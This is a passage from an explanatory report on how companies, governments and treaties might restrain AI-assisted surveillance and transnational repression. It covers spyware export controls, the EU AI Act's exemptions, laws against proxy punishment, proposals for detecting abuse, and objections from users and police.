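Microsoft disabled the services seven weeks after the article was published, but Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data within days of publication, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions. Microsoft still supplies other products to the ministry. Moving so much data must have taken time and money, but no evidence has emerged that the unit lost any recordings.

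In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on contracts with security bodies around the world and new channels for employees to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (Adelson, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site Ynet. If the checks work, they will stop some contracts before there is any data to move. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they work, because companies rarely disclose which customers they turn away.

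### Export controls

Governments can force an unwilling supplier to stop. The best evidence concerns spyware, which gives its operator the contents of a phone and so reveals the owner's closest relationships. Deibert (2026), who directs the Citizen Lab, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that before the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered in 2018, Saudi intelligence used Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, to listen for months to his conversations with Omar Abdulaziz, a fellow dissident. Investigators later found Pegasus on the devices of several other people close to Khashoggi, including relatives.

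In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group on its Entity List, which means American companies need a licence, normally refused, to supply it. Within weeks the credit-rating agency Moody's warned of a growing risk that NSO would default on its debts. The company survived, and American investors bought a controlling stake in 2025. The department added Intellexa, which makes the rival product Predator, to the list in 2023, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it the following year. The security company Recorded Future found that Predator's servers dwindled after exposure and sanctions, then reappeared within months. Such controls can hurt a vendor's finances and slow its work, but neither company stopped selling.

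The European Union tightened its export rules in 2021, and exporters now need a licence for unlisted surveillance technology if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. The rules depend on national governments to apply them and on exporters to be honest in their paperwork. Greece licensed an export of Predator spyware to Madagascar. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, a Munich spyware group, with supplying Turkey's intelligence service without a licence, and alleged that they had arranged the sale through a company in Bulgaria. FinFisher had by then gone bankrupt, so a criminal investigation can put a vendor out of business, though in this case years after the delivery.

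Ordinary software is harder to control. American law has restricted sales of crime-control equipment to China since the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but IBM's agents could sell link-analysis software to Chinese police throughout the 2010s because banks and insurers use it too. In 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over Xinjiang, including the regional police and eight technology companies. *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (Dergacheva, 2026) describes governments that now sell such technology to one another. American and European licences do not cover those sales.

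Control lists name products such as interception equipment, so they are a poor fit for a chatbot, which gave the Malian consultant code and advice in a conversation. Governments can, however, directly restrict access to a hosted model. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) mention a US export control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to new models soon after their release in June. The directive concerned the models themselves, not surveillance, but a government could use the same power to cut off a particular country's police, though not from a model they had already downloaded.

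### Laws on use

The EU's AI Act bans some practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Since February 2025 nobody may use AI in the EU to predict that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of them, or to infer someone's religion or political opinions from biometric data such as their face. The Act also forbids scoring people by their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to harm in an unrelated setting or to harm out of proportion to what they did. A university that rejected Pavel because software had marked him down for his brother's articles would probably break that rule. But the Act does not ban mapping relationships, and a police officer could lawfully use such a map to question Pavel.

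The Act's largest gap is its exemption for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which covers private contractors as well as state agencies. Because of the word "exclusively", a police force that also uses such a system to investigate burglaries must follow the Act in that work. An intelligence service such as Hungary's, which reportedly bought Webloc, can stay outside the Act. The Act also lets a European company build a system for a customer outside the EU that would be forbidden within it, unless export rules prevent this. Harrison and Wisniak list broad national security exemptions and weak transparency duties among the gaps that let such systems spread.

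The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect international law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day. China, Iran and Mali had no part in negotiating it.

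Older treaties come much closer to forbidding the proxy punishment that relationship maps are used for. Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention says that nobody under its protection may be punished for an offence "he or she has not personally committed", and bans collective penalties. The article applies in wars between states and under occupation, and a later protocol extends the ban to civil wars. Israel's Supreme Court has nonetheless allowed the army to demolish attackers' homes on the ground that the purpose is deterrence, not punishment. Many international lawyers reject that distinction, since proxy punishment is nearly always meant to deter someone.

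In peacetime, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary interference with a person's privacy, family and correspondence. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. It has ratified two more specific treaties. The UN Convention against Torture counts severe suffering as torture when an official inflicts it to punish someone for what "a third person" did, or to coerce that third person. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children from punishment for the opinions or activities of their parents or other family members. If Pavel is under 18, jailing him for a week over his brother's articles violates that convention, even if the police register was accurate. Mali is bound by both conventions and by the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, under which punishment "can be imposed only on the offender".

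Courts cannot readily enforce these duties against a powerful state. Such cases run into state immunity, territorial limits on jurisdiction and geopolitical interests, according to Citizen Lab's *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), which summarizes a journal article on governments that threaten exiles. In the article, Anstis and Michaelsen propose clarifying that human rights duties apply across borders and strengthening review at the UN. They want democracies to respond the same way whichever government is responsible.

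The country where an exile lives can at least prosecute people who track or pressure the exile there. In 2017 agents flew an elderly man from China to New Jersey to persuade his son to return, and a retired New York police sergeant working as a private investigator helped trace the son. A Brooklyn jury convicted the investigator and two other men in 2023. President Trump pardoned the investigator two years later, and several defendants in China never stood trial.

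### Warning, detection and evidence

Pundyk and colleagues want AI companies to treat transnational repression, meaning a government's use of threats or force against people abroad, as a category separate from domestic surveillance and influence campaigns. Their proposals are based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should address harm they are involved in.

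Pundyk and colleagues propose that companies warn the people targeted. Google and Apple already tell users when a state-backed attacker goes after their accounts. But the Uyghurs whose messages Claude sorted were not the AI company's customers, so it may have no way to contact them. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities in a language and form that people can use. Uyghurs would learn little from a general notice that Beijing watches them. A notice that someone had copied messages from a particular set of WhatsApp groups would let the administrators look for the account responsible, but it would also alert the operator and might frighten members into leaving.

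Another proposal is to look for combinations of activity instead of words such as "dissident". An account that monitors social media, works out where people are, notes their weaknesses and infers their politics is more suspicious than one that does only one of these things. As with police looking for organisers in a whole population, reducing false flags matters more than catching every surveillance desk. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom run surveillance desks, and a filter catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It flags about 100,900 accounts, fewer than 1 percent of them correctly. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing them would take about 25,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 13 people. If a combination rule still caught the 900 but cut false flags to one in 100,000, it would flag about 1,900 accounts, and reviewing them would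 take under 500 hours. In practice, such a rule would probably also miss more of the desks.

Some of the harmless accounts would belong to people doing valuable work. Human Rights Watch identified Ms. T's sister by calling a number from a leaked police list, and a researcher using AI for similar work might trigger every part of the rule. The company also sees only the part of an operation that uses its model, which in the Syrian case was the analysis and not the collection.

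Pundyk and colleagues also ask companies to keep detailed records of each incident, including who was behind it. Civil suits and criminal investigations have already followed cases in which digital repression led to physical harm, according to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the Chinese edition of the news article on their commentary. It adds that what companies may keep depends on local law and remains in dispute. A company that preserved the record of the Syrian operation would also hold a copy of the relationship map, because the record would contain the operator's profiles of Uyghurs and the note of who had family in Xinjiang. That copy could leak, as Afghans' applications to Britain did, which is a reason to remove the names from most copies and let very few people open the original.

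By 8 November 2026 the article's writers had found no public reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

### Objections from users and police

These measures require companies to look at what their customers write. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell a friend, and a company that scans for one kind of harm will face demands to report others. CIVICUS Lens' *Without legal requirements, safeguards depend largely on each company's policies* (2026), an interview with the AI governance researcher Caio Machado, mentions 38 lawsuits against OpenAI. In one, the government of British Columbia accuses the company of failing to warn police about a user who later killed eight people. A duty to warn may be reasonable in Canada, but in a country where the police want to know who is asking about asylum, it would make companies report those users.

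Safeguards can also block lawful detectives. An officer investigating a smuggling ring may ask a model to chart who knows whom, and the request can look the same as one from a state security bureau. The text does not show differences such as a court's permission. A company could offer such functions only to agencies that it has checked and that accept an outside audit, and refuse anonymous subscribers. This would cost more than applying one rule to everyone. It would also have failed in Mali if Anthropic had treated the agency's status as sufficient, because the platform was designed to skip the warrant requirement.

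Companies also argue that customers they turn away will move to a less careful competitor. Some will, as the use of open-weight models in China suggests. But the argument is weaker for customers who chose an American service despite its restrictions, because they presumably thought it better than the alternatives. Pushing them onto a worse tool is only a modest gain, though, if that tool makes more mistakes, because those mistakes harm the people being mapped.

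### Which measures bind which operators

| Operator | Binds most | Binds somewhat | Binds least |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own engineers, such as China | export controls and withdrawal of services it cannot quickly replace | prosecution of its agents abroad | refusals, bans, foreign laws on AI |
| State that buys in its engineering, such as Mali | bans before the software is finished | export controls, withdrawal of services | foreign laws on AI |
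| Contractor | sanctions and criminal law | bans, then refusals | human rights treaties, which bind states |
| Armed group | bans, then refusals | withdrawal of services | export licences, treaties |

Contractors are the easiest to restrain because they have registered names, bank accounts, staff who travel and customers in several countries. NSO Group's debts and the charges against FinFisher's managers did more visible damage to suppliers than any chatbot's refusal. An individual contractor such as the consultant in Bamako has less to lose from sanctions but depends more on a hosted model, so an early ban from the model would have hurt him more than sanctions.

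None of the measures in the table tightly constrains a large hostile state. China can replace most foreign products, its police answer to no foreign court, and the most labour-intensive part of its coercion, visiting and detaining relatives, needs no imported technology. Export controls rank first only because they delay China. The same measures are more effective against smaller states, which have fewer engineers and fewer alternatives, although Mali's platform shows how little can be done once the software is installed.

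The ranking for armed groups is the least certain. Anthropic attributes its surveillance cases to state-aligned actors, contractors and spyware vendors, so none of them involves an armed group. Such groups are already illegal, so a licence requirement adds little. They usually have few programmers, so a hosted model is useful to them and a ban would hinder them. But a Mexican cartel managed without one by hiring a hacker, and Haji Bakr's plan needed only young men who knew their own villages.
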